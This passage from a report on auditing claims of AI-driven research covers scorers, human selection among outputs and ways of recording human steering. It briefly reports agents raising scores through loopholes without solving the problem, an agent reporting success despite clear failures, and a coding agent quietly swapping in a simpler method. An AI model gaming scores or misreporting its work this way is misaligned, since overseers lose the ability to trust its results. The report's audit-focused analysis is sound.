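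The opposing view is that AI companies already know many of the numbers they want to improve, such as training speed, running cost and accuracy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also credits the system with finding better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage in two days, when earlier efforts had taken people months. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They also question whether agents need good taste in research directions, since trying a diverse set may be enough.

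In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the weak-to-strong result as a sign of wide-ranging automation, but he also identifies proposing research directions as the only meaningful human role left in that project. The two points are compatible. The practical disagreement is about how much of AI research consists of improving a known score and how much consists of finding the right one.

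The value of a higher score probably depends on the kind of research. In chip design or storage rules, the score can be very close to what the company wants, so a higher score is useful in itself. In the weak-to-strong project, the score on two small models was a proxy for success on much larger ones, and the one production test showed no clear gain. An agent that excels at the first kind of research may still need people to check whether higher scores in the second kind reflect real progress.

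Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **Time records from AI companies.** If researchers spend a tenth of their time on choosing questions and revising scorers, these results bear on most of their work. If they spend half, a large part remains untested.
- **Runs without a human scorer.** Researchers could give agents a broad aim, such as making a model more honest, and have them write their own scorers. Other researchers would do the same, and a hidden test would compare the resulting models. Equal results would count strongly against the view that people have to formulate the problem.
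- **Results after deployment.** If methods that win on a research score usually also help in production, then optimising known scores is worth a lot. If most of them fail as the weak-to-strong method did, people still have to do much of the work of finding scores that matter.

### Auditing the scorer

An auditor should start by recording who wrote the scorer, including people who contributed indirectly. For ScientistTwo, this means the researchers who wrote the 107 papers as well as Google's team. If a model drafted the scorer, the auditor should note who checked it and what they changed. The auditor should also record the choice of problem, baseline and editable code, because a scorer that works well with one set of choices may be useless with another.

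The auditor should count how often people revised the scorer after seeing results, by comparing the dates of its saved versions with the dates of the runs. The auditor should also check the reason for each revision, because closing a loophole makes the score harder to earn, while dropping a test that the system kept failing makes it easier. Wen and colleagues closed loopholes after their agents repeatedly found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They patched the scoring environment several times and stopped using the mathematics and coding datasets for the search. To see how much the revisions mattered, the auditor can rescore the baseline and all the earlier candidates with the final version.

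The last step is to test the results with a second scorer that the system never saw. Someone else should write it before the run and use it only once. In the image classifier project, sorting the pictures cut the number of passes from 20 to 15. But if working out which pictures are easy takes as long as 8 passes, the new method takes as long as 23 passes and is slower than the old one. A second scorer that measured total time would show this.

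The second scorer has to differ enough from the first that the same shortcuts don't work on both. Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts in their mathematics and coding data also worked on test data from a different source, and they recommend using entirely new datasets. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic researchers used Petri, a separate audit that holds long conversations with a model, to test their agents' best method for making a model safer. The method still helped, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

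ScientistTwo's papers show how results can change under a second scorer. The system revises each paper in response to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. Nam and colleagues also had 49 papers rated by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions.

| Rounds of revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 24 |
| 1 | 39 | 36 |
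| 2 | 46 | 34 |

The first round added 16 acceptances from ScholarPeer and 12 from the Stanford reviewer, so about three-quarters of the improvement carried over to the Stanford reviewer. The second round added seven more from ScholarPeer and lost two from the Stanford reviewer. The loss of two could be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved the papers by any standard except ScholarPeer's.

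The auditor should also use the second scorer on human work. The 49 papers came from a set of 64 problems whose original papers the conference had chosen to highlight. ScholarPeer accepted 94 per cent of the AI papers and 80 per cent of the human ones, while the Stanford reviewer accepted 69 per cent of the AI papers and 97 per cent of the human ones.

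## Discarded runs and human selection

Nobody has written a reliable scorer for finished research papers, so when a system produces many of them, people usually read them and choose which to show. They can do this without changing a word, as the researchers did in the hypothetical weekend project when they submitted one paper out of twenty.

### How repeated tries change the odds

Suppose each run of a system has a probability p of producing an acceptable paper, and one run's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that at least one of N runs succeeds is

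1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single run fails, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N runs fail. With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success rises from 5 per cent with one run to 23 per cent with five runs and 71 per cent with 24.

The 71 per cent is the chance that at least one of the 24 papers is good, but someone still has to find it. A person who picks a paper at random gets a good one 5 per cent of the time, the same as with a single run, while a person who always recognises a good paper gets one 71 per cent of the time. The system does the same work in both cases, so the difference of 66 percentage points comes from the person's selection.

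The formula can mislead if p is an average over problems of very different difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures with one try at each. Further tries, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five.

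| Conjecture | Tries | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 | 6 |
| #126 | 4 | 4 |
| #1 | 4 | 2 |
| #548 | 3 | 1 |
| #571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

The average success rate is 14 out of 192, or 7 per cent, with about three tries per conjecture. With those numbers, the formula predicts that the model would solve about 12 of these 61 conjectures at least once, but it solved five. It solved two on every try, three on some tries and 56 on none, so repetition made a difference for only three conjectures. The rates are rough because the tries differed in budget and setup, but they show why an auditor should ask for the success rate on each problem.

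All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original benchmark run. The extra tries needed very little human judgement, though, because Lean's checker rejects any invalid proof, whereas machine learning papers have no such checker.

### Sakana's workshop experiment

In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference leadership and workshop organisers cooperated, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them. Yamada and colleagues state that they submitted the papers to no other venue, so no earlier rejections went unreported.

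The successful paper reported that penalising large changes in how a neural network represented successive symbols did not help it work out new arithmetic expressions. Three reviewers gave the paper 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in about the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers regardless of the reviews, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers should appear alongside human ones. The organisers therefore never made a final decision. They told the team they would very probably have accepted the paper, though Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it.

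The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each decision is independent, three ordinary workshop submissions have a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. They also have about a 22 per cent chance of one acceptance or none, so the AI papers' one acceptance in three is not strong evidence that they were worse than average. The team reviewed the papers itself and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

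In its announcement, Sakana AI wrote that people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked the three papers they thought were best for quality and diversity to submit. It did not say how many papers they had picked from, so readers at the time could not tell how selective they had been. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher, objected in TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* that this selection relied on human judgement.

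The numbers appeared a year later, in the supplement to Yamada and colleagues' 2026 paper.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions (the successful one) | 25 → 1 | 8 → 1 | 24 → 1 |
| Effects of wrongly labelled data | 25 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 7 → 1 |
| Crop pests | 136 → 1 | 16 → 1 | 6 → 1 |

The first two papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas. For the third, the team chose several datasets, including the pest pictures and a set of chest X-rays, from the public data site Kaggle. It then selected an idea that suited the pest pictures, so the human choice of data helped decide the research question.

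The figure of 136 is hard to reconcile with the team's 2025 technical report, which counted about twenty ideas in this batch. The 2026 paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the earlier figure covered only one round of idea generation. The new figure makes the selection ratio for ideas almost seven times as high, so an auditor should ask for the saved list of ideas as well as the total.

### What the selectors looked for

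People filtered the outputs in three steps. They first checked that each idea suited the workshop and that current models could realistically carry it out. Then they threw out experiments whose code had errors or whose design did not test the stated hypothesis. Finally, they looked for presentation problems, such as missing citations, figures that did not display, duplicated figures and papers of the wrong length.

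Three people read many AI-generated papers to select the submissions and also checked the code, according to the list of author contributions. A simple program could have done some of this work, such as searching for the "[?]" that marks a broken citation, but judging whether an experiment really tests its hypothesis takes a researcher. The account of the selection doesn't give the number of hours spent.

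The selected paper still had a serious flaw. Its program generated the training and test examples at random without checking for repeats, and about 57 per cent of the test set also appeared in the training set. Yamada and colleagues disclose this in their analysis of the code. The published workshop reviews do not mention it, and the reviewers would have had trouble spotting it from the paper alone.

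### Measuring selection in bits

A selection ratio can be converted into bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one candidate out of N takes log₂ N bits, and the bits from successive choices add up. For the successful paper, this gives

log₂ 25 + log₂ 8 + log₂ 24 = 4.6 + 3.0 + 4.6 = 12.2 bits

The three choices together amount to picking one paper out of 25 × 8 × 24 = 4,800, or 12.2 bits. The same calculation gives 10.0 bits for the paper on wrongly labelled data and 13.7 for the pest paper. Yamada and colleagues do not make this calculation. The 12.2 bits is an upper bound on the judgement that went into the three choices, and the true figure is probably a good deal lower.

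Some of the filters only checked formatting. Rejecting a draft because a figure failed to display reduces the number of candidates but takes no scientific judgement. The candidates were also not independent. Several drafts about the same experiment may be almost interchangeable, and Yamada and colleagues report that the system often produces very similar ideas in different runs. If 6 of the 24 drafts were equally good, choosing any one of them would take only log₂ (24/6) = 2 bits, compared with log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits for choosing one particular draft.

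The stages may also overlap. The supplement leaves unclear whether all 24 write-ups describe the one chosen experiment. If they covered all eight experiments, choosing a write-up also meant choosing its experiment, and the total falls to log₂(25 × 24), or 9.2 bits.

The number of bits measures how narrow a choice was, not how much it improved the result. Picking one of 24 identical papers, for example, would count as 4.6 bits without improving anything. The 12.2 bits also exclude decisions people made before the system produced anything, such as which workshop to enter.

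### Would the paper have existed anyway?

Yamada and colleagues answer the objection about selection by arguing that, without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers in their final form, together with others and "at a greater total cost". They are right that this paper would still have existed, since choosing a file does not alter its contents and a team that followed up every idea would have had this paper among its results.

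But if people hadn't chosen among the drafts, the paper probably wouldn't have reached the reviewers. Sakana and the organisers settled on three submissions to avoid overburdening the workshop, which received only 40 others. Even after people had chosen the ideas, the system produced 37 write-ups for the three papers. If the team had picked three at random, the chance of including the successful draft would have been 3 in 37, or about 8 per cent.

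Some of the other drafts might have passed too, especially those describing the same work. The reviewers saw only three of the 37 drafts, and one passed and two failed, so the number of acceptable drafts could be anything from 1 to 35. A system that writes 35 acceptable papers out of 37 is far more useful than one that writes only one, but both could have led to the same announcement. The supplement partly acknowledges this in its statement that the filtering "speaks to the reliability of the current pipeline".

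The reply also treats the extra cost as minor, which is reasonable only if nobody has to read the extra papers. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to judge an idea, an hour to check an experiment and half an hour to read a draft. The table below compares the filtering behind the successful paper with a process in which the system tries every idea eight times and writes up every experiment 24 times.

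| | Filter at each stage | Filter only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that people judge | 25 | 0 |
| Experiments that people check | 8 | 0 |
| Drafts that people read | 24 | 4,800 |
| Human hours | 22 | 2,400 |

Reading 4,800 drafts would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The team could have cut this to 100 hours by having the system write only one draft per experiment, but then the system might never have written the draft that succeeded. By choosing early, people saved a lot of computing time and an enormous amount of reading.

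### Could the Automated Reviewer have chosen?

A program that could pick out good papers would remove most of this human work. Sakana had already built a candidate, the Automated Reviewer. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to read the text of a paper and write five separate reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The model then combines the reviews into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

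The team tested it on ICLR submissions from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. For a human comparison, the team used a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers.

| | Automated Reviewer | Second human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers it wrongly rejects | 17% | 52% |
| Share of rejected papers it wrongly accepts | 52% | 17% |
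| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. By this measure the Automated Reviewer did as well as people, but it accepted more bad papers and rejected fewer good ones. This matters for selection because most unfiltered papers are weak. If 50 out of 1,000 drafts were good, the Automated Reviewer would, at these error rates, accept about 42 good drafts and 494 bad ones, so only 8 per cent of its accepted drafts would be good. The human committee would accept 24 good drafts and about 162 bad ones, so 13 per cent of its accepted drafts would be good.

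Neither would be much use as the only filter, but a stricter prompt helps. In the team's comparison of prompts, an instruction to reject papers when in doubt cut wrongful acceptances from 45 to 18 per cent but raised wrongful rejections from 15 to 41 per cent. With the stricter prompt, about 15 per cent of the accepted drafts in this example would be good, which is slightly better than the human committee's result. Someone still has to decide how strict the prompt should be.

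Another option is to take the paper that the Automated Reviewer scores highest. On the 2025 papers, it ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 65 per cent of the time. If one of 24 drafts is good, and the scores of good and bad drafts follow bell curves of equal width, the good draft would get the highest score about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a random pick.

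Sakana's selectors also had more information than either kind of reviewer. They could read the code, whereas the Automated Reviewer receives only the text of the finished paper, so it cannot check whether the program carried out the stated idea.

With its normal prompt, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three workshop papers. After the team adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. This is weak evidence that it could have replaced the people who selected the papers, because accepting one of the three at random would have matched the reviewers' choice a third of the time. Yamada and colleagues also don't say whether they adjusted the prompt before or after they knew the workshop's scores. Most importantly, people had already picked the three papers, so the Automated Reviewer was not tested on finding the successful one among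 the 37 drafts.

A direct test would compare three ways of choosing papers. Suppose a system writes ten papers on each of 30 topics. For each topic, a person picks one paper, the Automated Reviewer picks one, and one is drawn at random. Outside reviewers then judge all the chosen papers without knowing how each was chosen.

| Chosen by | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 3 of 30 | 10% |
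| Automated Reviewer | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Person | 15 of 30 | 50% |

With these results, human selection would have raised the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points over chance. The person's lead of 30 points over the Automated Reviewer has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 23 points, so it is probably real. The Automated Reviewer's lead of 10 points over a random choice has a margin of about 18 points and could easily be luck. The random picks are the most useful part of the test for an auditor, because they show what a user would get from the system without a skilled reader to choose among its outputs.

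### A study that counted its failures

Google DeepMind was more open when it tested its AI agent, Aletheia, on Erdős's problems. Aletheia uses a Gemini model to write a solution, check it and revise it, and it can stop without an answer if it finds nothing convincing. In December 2025, a team ran it on all 700 problems then marked as open on Thomas Bloom's website, which lists Erdős's problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that they wanted a fuller picture of what AI can do because people tend to report only the successes.

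| What remained | Number | What removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Possible solutions | 212 | Aletheia's own checks |
| Solutions that people could grade | 200 | Ambiguity, for example in the question |
| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians found serious errors |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | Mathematicians found misreadings |
| Credited as new | 4 | People found earlier solutions |

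Fifty of the technically correct solutions were worthless because Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Of the other 13, five pointed to a published solution, and four repeated a published solution that Aletheia had apparently not looked up. Two of the last four answered only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper on its own.

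The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Feng and colleagues report that 6.5 per cent of the solutions were "meaningfully correct", which is 13 out of the 200 they could grade. Those 13 are 1.9 per cent of the 700 problems attempted, and the four new results are 0.6 per cent. All these figures are accurate, and readers can calculate them because the team published every stage. They describe a model from November 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems succeed.

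People did most of the selection across these stages. Aletheia narrowed 700 problems to 212 possible solutions, which is log₂(700/212), or 1.7 bits of selection. People narrowed the 212 to 4, which is 5.7 bits, more than three-quarters of the total. By giving up on some problems, Aletheia still saved the mathematicians from reading nearly 500 more attempts. It ran for about a week. The first round of human checking, mostly by mathematicians outside their own specialities, lasted until about 21 December. Specialists then had to examine the surviving solutions in detail.

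Checking whether a solution is new can take longer still. In a February version of the full account, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the team reduced its count of new solutions to five after reclassifying one as a rediscovery, and by March the count was four. The answer to one of the rediscovered problems was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently hadn't realised they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, because someone may still find other earlier solutions.

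The team was similarly open about a smaller test, FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept almost entirely offline. The team ran Aletheia twice, with a different Gemini model each time, and reported that the better of the two answers was correct for six problems. It also published the results of each run, which show four correct answers in one and five in the other, though experts disagreed about one of the five. The score of six depends on someone being able to tell which of two answers is right.

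### Figures that a claim should disclose

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Anyone who claims that an AI produced a result on its own should publish at least the following figures:

- how many problems, ideas, experiments and finished outputs the system attempted or produced, and how many remained after each stage
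- who or what made each cut, by what rule, and whether they set the rule before seeing the outputs
- how many hours people spent on choosing and checking, including searches for earlier work
- how much the computing cost, including the discarded runs
- how many outputs went to outside judges, how many passed, and how often ordinary human submissions pass
- how a random sample of the discarded outputs did when the same judges assessed them

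Most of these figures take little effort to record during a project but are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The last one takes extra work, and a team without the resources for it can at least release the discarded outputs for others to judge. An honest announcement of the weekend project could be short: "The system wrote twenty papers on a question we chose. We spent ten hours reading them and sent the best one to a workshop, which accepted it. Nobody outside our team has reviewed the other nineteen."

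## Human steering during a run and how it is recorded

When people step in during a run, their own ideas can end up in the result, which doesn't happen when they only choose among finished papers. These interventions range from restarting a crashed program to telling the agent that its main idea is wrong.

### Kinds of intervention

| Intervention | Example | Can it supply the substance of a result? |
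|---|---|---|
| Fixing the software | Restarting a crashed program | Rarely |
| Granting or refusing time | Stopping one experiment and extending another | Not directly, but it affects which results exist |
| Redirecting the work | Telling the agent to test a different hypothesis | Yes |
| Correcting an error | Pointing out an unfair comparison | Yes, if the result would otherwise have been wrong |
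| Rewriting text | Fixing the grammar, or weakening a claim | Only if the meaning changes |
| Making figures | Redrawing a chart, or choosing what to plot | Only if the person also chooses the data |

Each kind of intervention covers a wide range, so the label matters less than what the person had to know to make it. If someone with no knowledge of the subject could have done the same thing, the intervention probably didn't supply any of the research.

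In the invented image classifier project, nobody intervened all weekend. Suppose instead that the agent works on a single paper, and one of the researchers checks on it for half an hour on Saturday. The disk is full and a program has crashed, so she deletes some old files. She also sees that the agent is using file size to decide which pictures are easy, and types, "Small files aren't always easy pictures." The agent switches to a better measure, based on how often a small network gets each picture wrong, and the method works.

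Anyone could have deleted the files, but writing the six-word message required an understanding of the problem, and the paper may have depended on that message. An auditor could test this by restarting the agent several times from its state just before the message, without sending it. If the agent usually dropped file size anyway, she only saved it some time, but if it never did, she supplied a crucial step.

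### Zochi and Carl

In 2025, ACL, a leading venue for language processing research, accepted a peer-reviewed paper by Intology's AI system, Zochi, to its main conference. According to the company's announcement, *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, people are involved only in preparing the manuscript, where their work is "typically limited to figure creation, citation formatting, and minor fixes". The programs that score Zochi's methods stay unmodified throughout testing.

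If that is all people did, they contributed little of the science. But "typically" describes Zochi's usual practice, which may not match what happened with this paper, and a "minor fix" could mean correcting a comma or changing a number in a results table. An auditor could settle this by comparing Zochi's draft with the submitted version.

Carl, the Autoscience Institute's AI system, had papers accepted in the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025. AI News (2025) lists the human work behind them. People gave "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages to avoid wasting computing time. They corrected and formatted citations, and copied text by hand from models Carl could not reach automatically. For the first paper, they also helped with the related-work section and the language. Before submission, they reviewed every line of code and reran the experiments.

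Autoscience says that the stop signals do not influence the specifics of the research. This is true within each project, but the signals can still change the average quality of the finished papers. Suppose Carl starts 20 projects, two of which would lead to good papers. If nobody stops any, 10 per cent of its papers are good. If people stop 15 of the weak projects partway, Carl finishes five papers and 40 per cent are good. An auditor would therefore need to know how many projects people stopped.

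In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI criticised another group's "partially AI-generated manuscripts". It did not name the group, but the details match Carl. Sakana objected that people had written the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations, whereas nobody had modified Sakana's own papers. It added that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements and that the reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection, but it still called the results impressive.

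The point about related work is partly fair, because reviewers use that section to judge whether a paper is new. But Sakana's criticism focuses on who wrote the text and leaves out the stop signals, which probably mattered more to the science. Sakana's team had made similar choices when it picked which ideas to pursue and which papers to submit. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) call this "meta-selection" and do not count it as human intervention in the content. They compare it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, which is a good comparison, though professors usually get some credit for that judgement.

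Sakana's team may also have steered the experiments. According to the announcement, the team "encouraged" the system to repeat the experiments it had selected for the papers. This could refer to the reruns built into the scaffold, in which case nobody intervened during the run. If someone typed the request, it was a scientific intervention, because researchers repeat experiments to tell real effects from chance.

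Buntz (2025) reports in *R&D World* that Autoscience responded by arguing that Carl had three of four papers accepted against Sakana's one of three, and that Carl's papers had passed the organisers' final review. The difference in acceptance rates means little, because if both systems were equally good and chance decided which four of the seven papers were accepted, Carl would have at least three acceptances 37 per cent of the time. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the amount of human help varied between Carl's papers.

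An improved version of Carl then wrote a full-length paper, which another ICLR workshop accepted. Autoscience told Buntz that people had edited only the citations and formatting. The paper built on an idea from the earlier submissions, so an auditor should ask who chose that idea. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, also said that Carl often tried to collect new data and that the team had blocked this.

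Other developers have claimed less for their systems. *The AI Scientist* and Carl were presented as authors, whereas *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that human researchers produced with the system "as a tool". People checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript, and the artificial life conference ALIFE accepted the paper as a talk. Readers of that description are unlikely to overestimate what the system did.

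### Lossfunk's four attempts

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a research paper with little scaffolding. Their group, Lossfunk, built six agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and passed notes to one another through shared files. The agents had tools to read, write and list files and to search the internet. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

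The system combined pairs of published papers into new ideas, up to 15 in each of three areas of machine learning. Models then picked the best three in each area. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote the original papers whether the ideas were good and feasible, and chose four to pursue.

Three of the four attempts failed. In one, the system was supposed to combine a model of a changing environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. When training ran too slowly, the coding agent replaced the planner with a simpler standard method, so it was no longer testing the original idea. In other cases, the system reported success despite clear failures, or kept testing a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95 per cent worse than published results.

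The fourth attempt tested whether a model gives more varied answers to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training, than to an ordinary prompt. The method worked badly, and the paper explained why. One reason was that well-trained models refuse in much the same words each time. Agents4Science 2025 accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions (19 per cent). One human and two AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept, and a third AI reviewer rated it a strong accept.

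One success in four attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 1 to 81 per cent. The models also date from 2025, so the failures are weak evidence about current models. The attempts are more useful as a case study in recording human work, because Trehan and Chopra describe the human work twice, in the conference's involvement checklist and in the main text of their report.

| Stage | Share in the checklist | Human role in the checklist | Human role in the main text |
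|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 50–95% AI | Setting the area to search | Choosing the idea, with advice from outside experts |
| Experimental design | At least 95% AI | High-level approval | Switching the system from one hypothesis per project to several |
| Running and analysis | At least 95% AI | Supplying access codes for a data site | Catching meaningless output that the system had not flagged |
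| Writing | At least 95% AI | A final check and minor copy-editing | Two rounds of editing with Claude Code, the second to tone down claims |

The main text describes more human work at every stage, most of all in the analysis. Noticing that an output is meaningless takes scientific knowledge, unlike supplying an access code, and the paper might have been worthless if nobody had noticed. People also gave the coding agent further instructions while experiments were running and stopped most of those that failed themselves, although the system had an agent to decide what to do after a failure.

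Trehan and Chopra disclosed all of this, so there is no sign they meant to hide it. They may have thought of autonomy as the share of code and text the AI wrote, which could well have been over 95 per cent.

### What does "95 per cent autonomous" measure?

The two researchers have described the work as "only 95% autonomous". The number probably comes from the checklist, where 95 per cent is the threshold for the highest category. The researchers do not state in the printed scoring key what the percentage is a percentage of.

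The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the agent in the invented project works for 48 hours and writes a 6,000-word paper. People spend two hours on the question and half an hour on the Saturday visit, and a colleague has already spent 40 hours on the code base. People make four of the ten decisions that change the course of the work.

| What is counted | People | AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
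| Words in the paper | 0 | 6,000 | 100% |
| Hours, without the code base | 2.5 | 48 | 95% |
| Hours, with the code base | 42.5 | 48 | 53% |
| Decisions that changed the work | 4 | 6 | 60% |

Measuring by hours also lowers the AI share when the model is faster. If a faster model did the same work in 24 hours, the AI share without the code base would fall from 95 to 91 per cent, even though people had done no more work.

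Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, argue that such a percentage has no stable meaning unless its author says what it measures. They also point out that contributions can depend on one another. In the invented project, the agent's code was certainly necessary for the result, and the researcher's message may have been too. If removing either would have prevented the result, each is responsible for 100 per cent of it by that test, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

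### Checklists and categories

On the Agents4Science checklist, authors give each stage of the research a letter and a short explanation. A means people did at least 95 per cent of the work, B means they did 50 to 95 per cent, C means the AI did 50 to 95 per cent, and D means it did at least 95 per cent. The form is quick to fill in and, unlike a single overall percentage, separates the stages. But a stage in which people did nearly half the work gets the same C as one in which they did 6 per cent.

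The explanations are more informative than the letters, but they depend on the authors' memory and honesty. Authors may also have reasons to exaggerate the AI's role. Feng and colleagues observe that mathematicians can get more publicity for their work by doing so.

Tian and Narayanan instead propose classifying what happened at each stage. Authors report whether people specified the question precisely, AI substantially changed it, or AI found it with only broad guidance. They also report whether people used a direct prompt, a long exchange with the model, or an automated search to reach the solution. Other scales cover who checked the reasoning, how rigorous the computations were, and who wrote the explanation.

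An auditor can check a category such as "long exchange with the model" against the saved conversation, which isn't possible with a percentage. A project may need more than one category. Lossfunk's experiments ran in an automated loop, but people also gave the agent instructions along the way, so reporting only the loop would leave out the human steering.

### DeepMind's levels and interaction cards

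Feng and colleagues rate mathematical results on two separate scales. The first is for autonomy:

- **H:** People produced the core mathematics, and any AI contribution was minor.
- **C:** People and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A:** AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second scale measures significance. Level 0 covers results with negligible novelty, such as a solution to a contest problem, and level 1 covers new results too minor for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable research, level 3 is a major advance and level 4 is a landmark breakthrough. Rating autonomy and significance separately prevents readers from assuming, as they often do, that a result is important because an AI produced it alone. For example, Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 was A1, meaning autonomous but minor.

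The team's highest-rated autonomous result, at A2, was a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. People posed the questions and wrote the final paper, but Aletheia supplied all the mathematics. Sakana and DeepMind disagree about which part of a paper has to come from the AI. This paper would not be fully AI-generated by Sakana's standard, because people wrote the text, while the human-written related-work section in Carl's first paper would hardly matter by DeepMind's.

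Assigning a level also requires judging what people could have done. In one computer science paper, Aletheia found a better mathematical bound than any of the mathematicians or other models that had tried. Feng and colleagues still rated the paper H, on the grounds that the contribution was a minor portion of it and the human authors could have supplied it themselves. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the weaker bounds that several mathematicians had found.

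The team also publishes *human-AI interaction cards*, which list in order the main steps that led to a result. One card covers a paper that extended the solution to Erdős problem 1051, which concerns infinite sums built from products of neighbouring numbers in a sequence.

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| People | Gave Aletheia the original problem, which involves products of two neighbouring numbers |
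| Aletheia | Solved it correctly |
| People | Stated and proved a version for longer products, then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Proposed raising each number to its own power, with a rough argument for why this should work |
| People | Weakened one of the conditions, completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the result was the best possible |

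The card shows why the team rated this paper C. People decided to go beyond the original problem, the model suggested how, and people proved the final theorem, a division of work that a single percentage would not show.

A card is still a summary written by people who took part. Feng and colleagues describe their interactions as clean enough for cards, but found this one "too messy to replicate exactly" when they tried to repeat it with another system. The links to the original prompts and outputs are therefore essential. When AI played an essential part in a result, Feng and colleagues recommend publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the main new ideas.

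The cards also leave out failures. The card for the A2 paper lists three questions and three correct answers, but the paper came out of a larger effort to test models on research problems, and the models made no progress on most of them. Feng and colleagues add that finding the rare successes may take a good sense of what the AI can do. The cards don't record this skill either, though it is a human contribution.

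### Dialog reports

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to turn a saved conversation into a record of who decided what. Its *dialog report* numbers every message that has some content and quotes the human's words exactly. It also counts corrections, which are messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. The report counts the human's corrections, the AI's corrections, and requests about language or formatting separately.

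The report identifies the *inflection points*, where the research changed direction. For each one, it gives the decisive quotation, what the human and the AI each contributed, and what the AI could have done better. The entry for the Saturday visit might look like this.

| Decisive message | Human contribution | AI contribution | What the AI could have done better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small files aren't always easy pictures." | Noticed that file size was a poor measure of difficulty | Found a better measure, wrote the code and tested it | Looked at some of the pictures before choosing a measure |

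Suppose the researcher also asked for a comparison with a published result, but dropped the request when the agent pointed out that the other study had used larger pictures. The report would then count one correction by her and one by the agent. If she asked for British spelling, the report would count that under language. The files she deleted wouldn't appear, because she deleted them outside the conversation.

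Eigner and colleagues deliberately give no overall "AI share". They argue that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and an author's final approval can't be measured in a common unit. Counting corrections also takes judgement, so the report has to state its rule for what counts as one and give totals with and without borderline messages.

The method hasn't had much testing. Eigner and colleagues ran another part of their framework on a small example with two mathematical claims, but they did not produce a dialog report for it. A useful first test would be to have two people separately write reports on the same conversation and compare the inflection points they identify. The method would miss any decision made in a meeting or a private chat.

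### Automatic scores

Reading every conversation takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the measurement. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, present CoTrace, which tries to work out who shaped the goals of a project. It uses language models to do the following:

1. Identify what the conversation is meant to produce, and split each message into separate actions.
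2. List the requirements for the outcome, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan, and track when someone adds, changes or deletes one.
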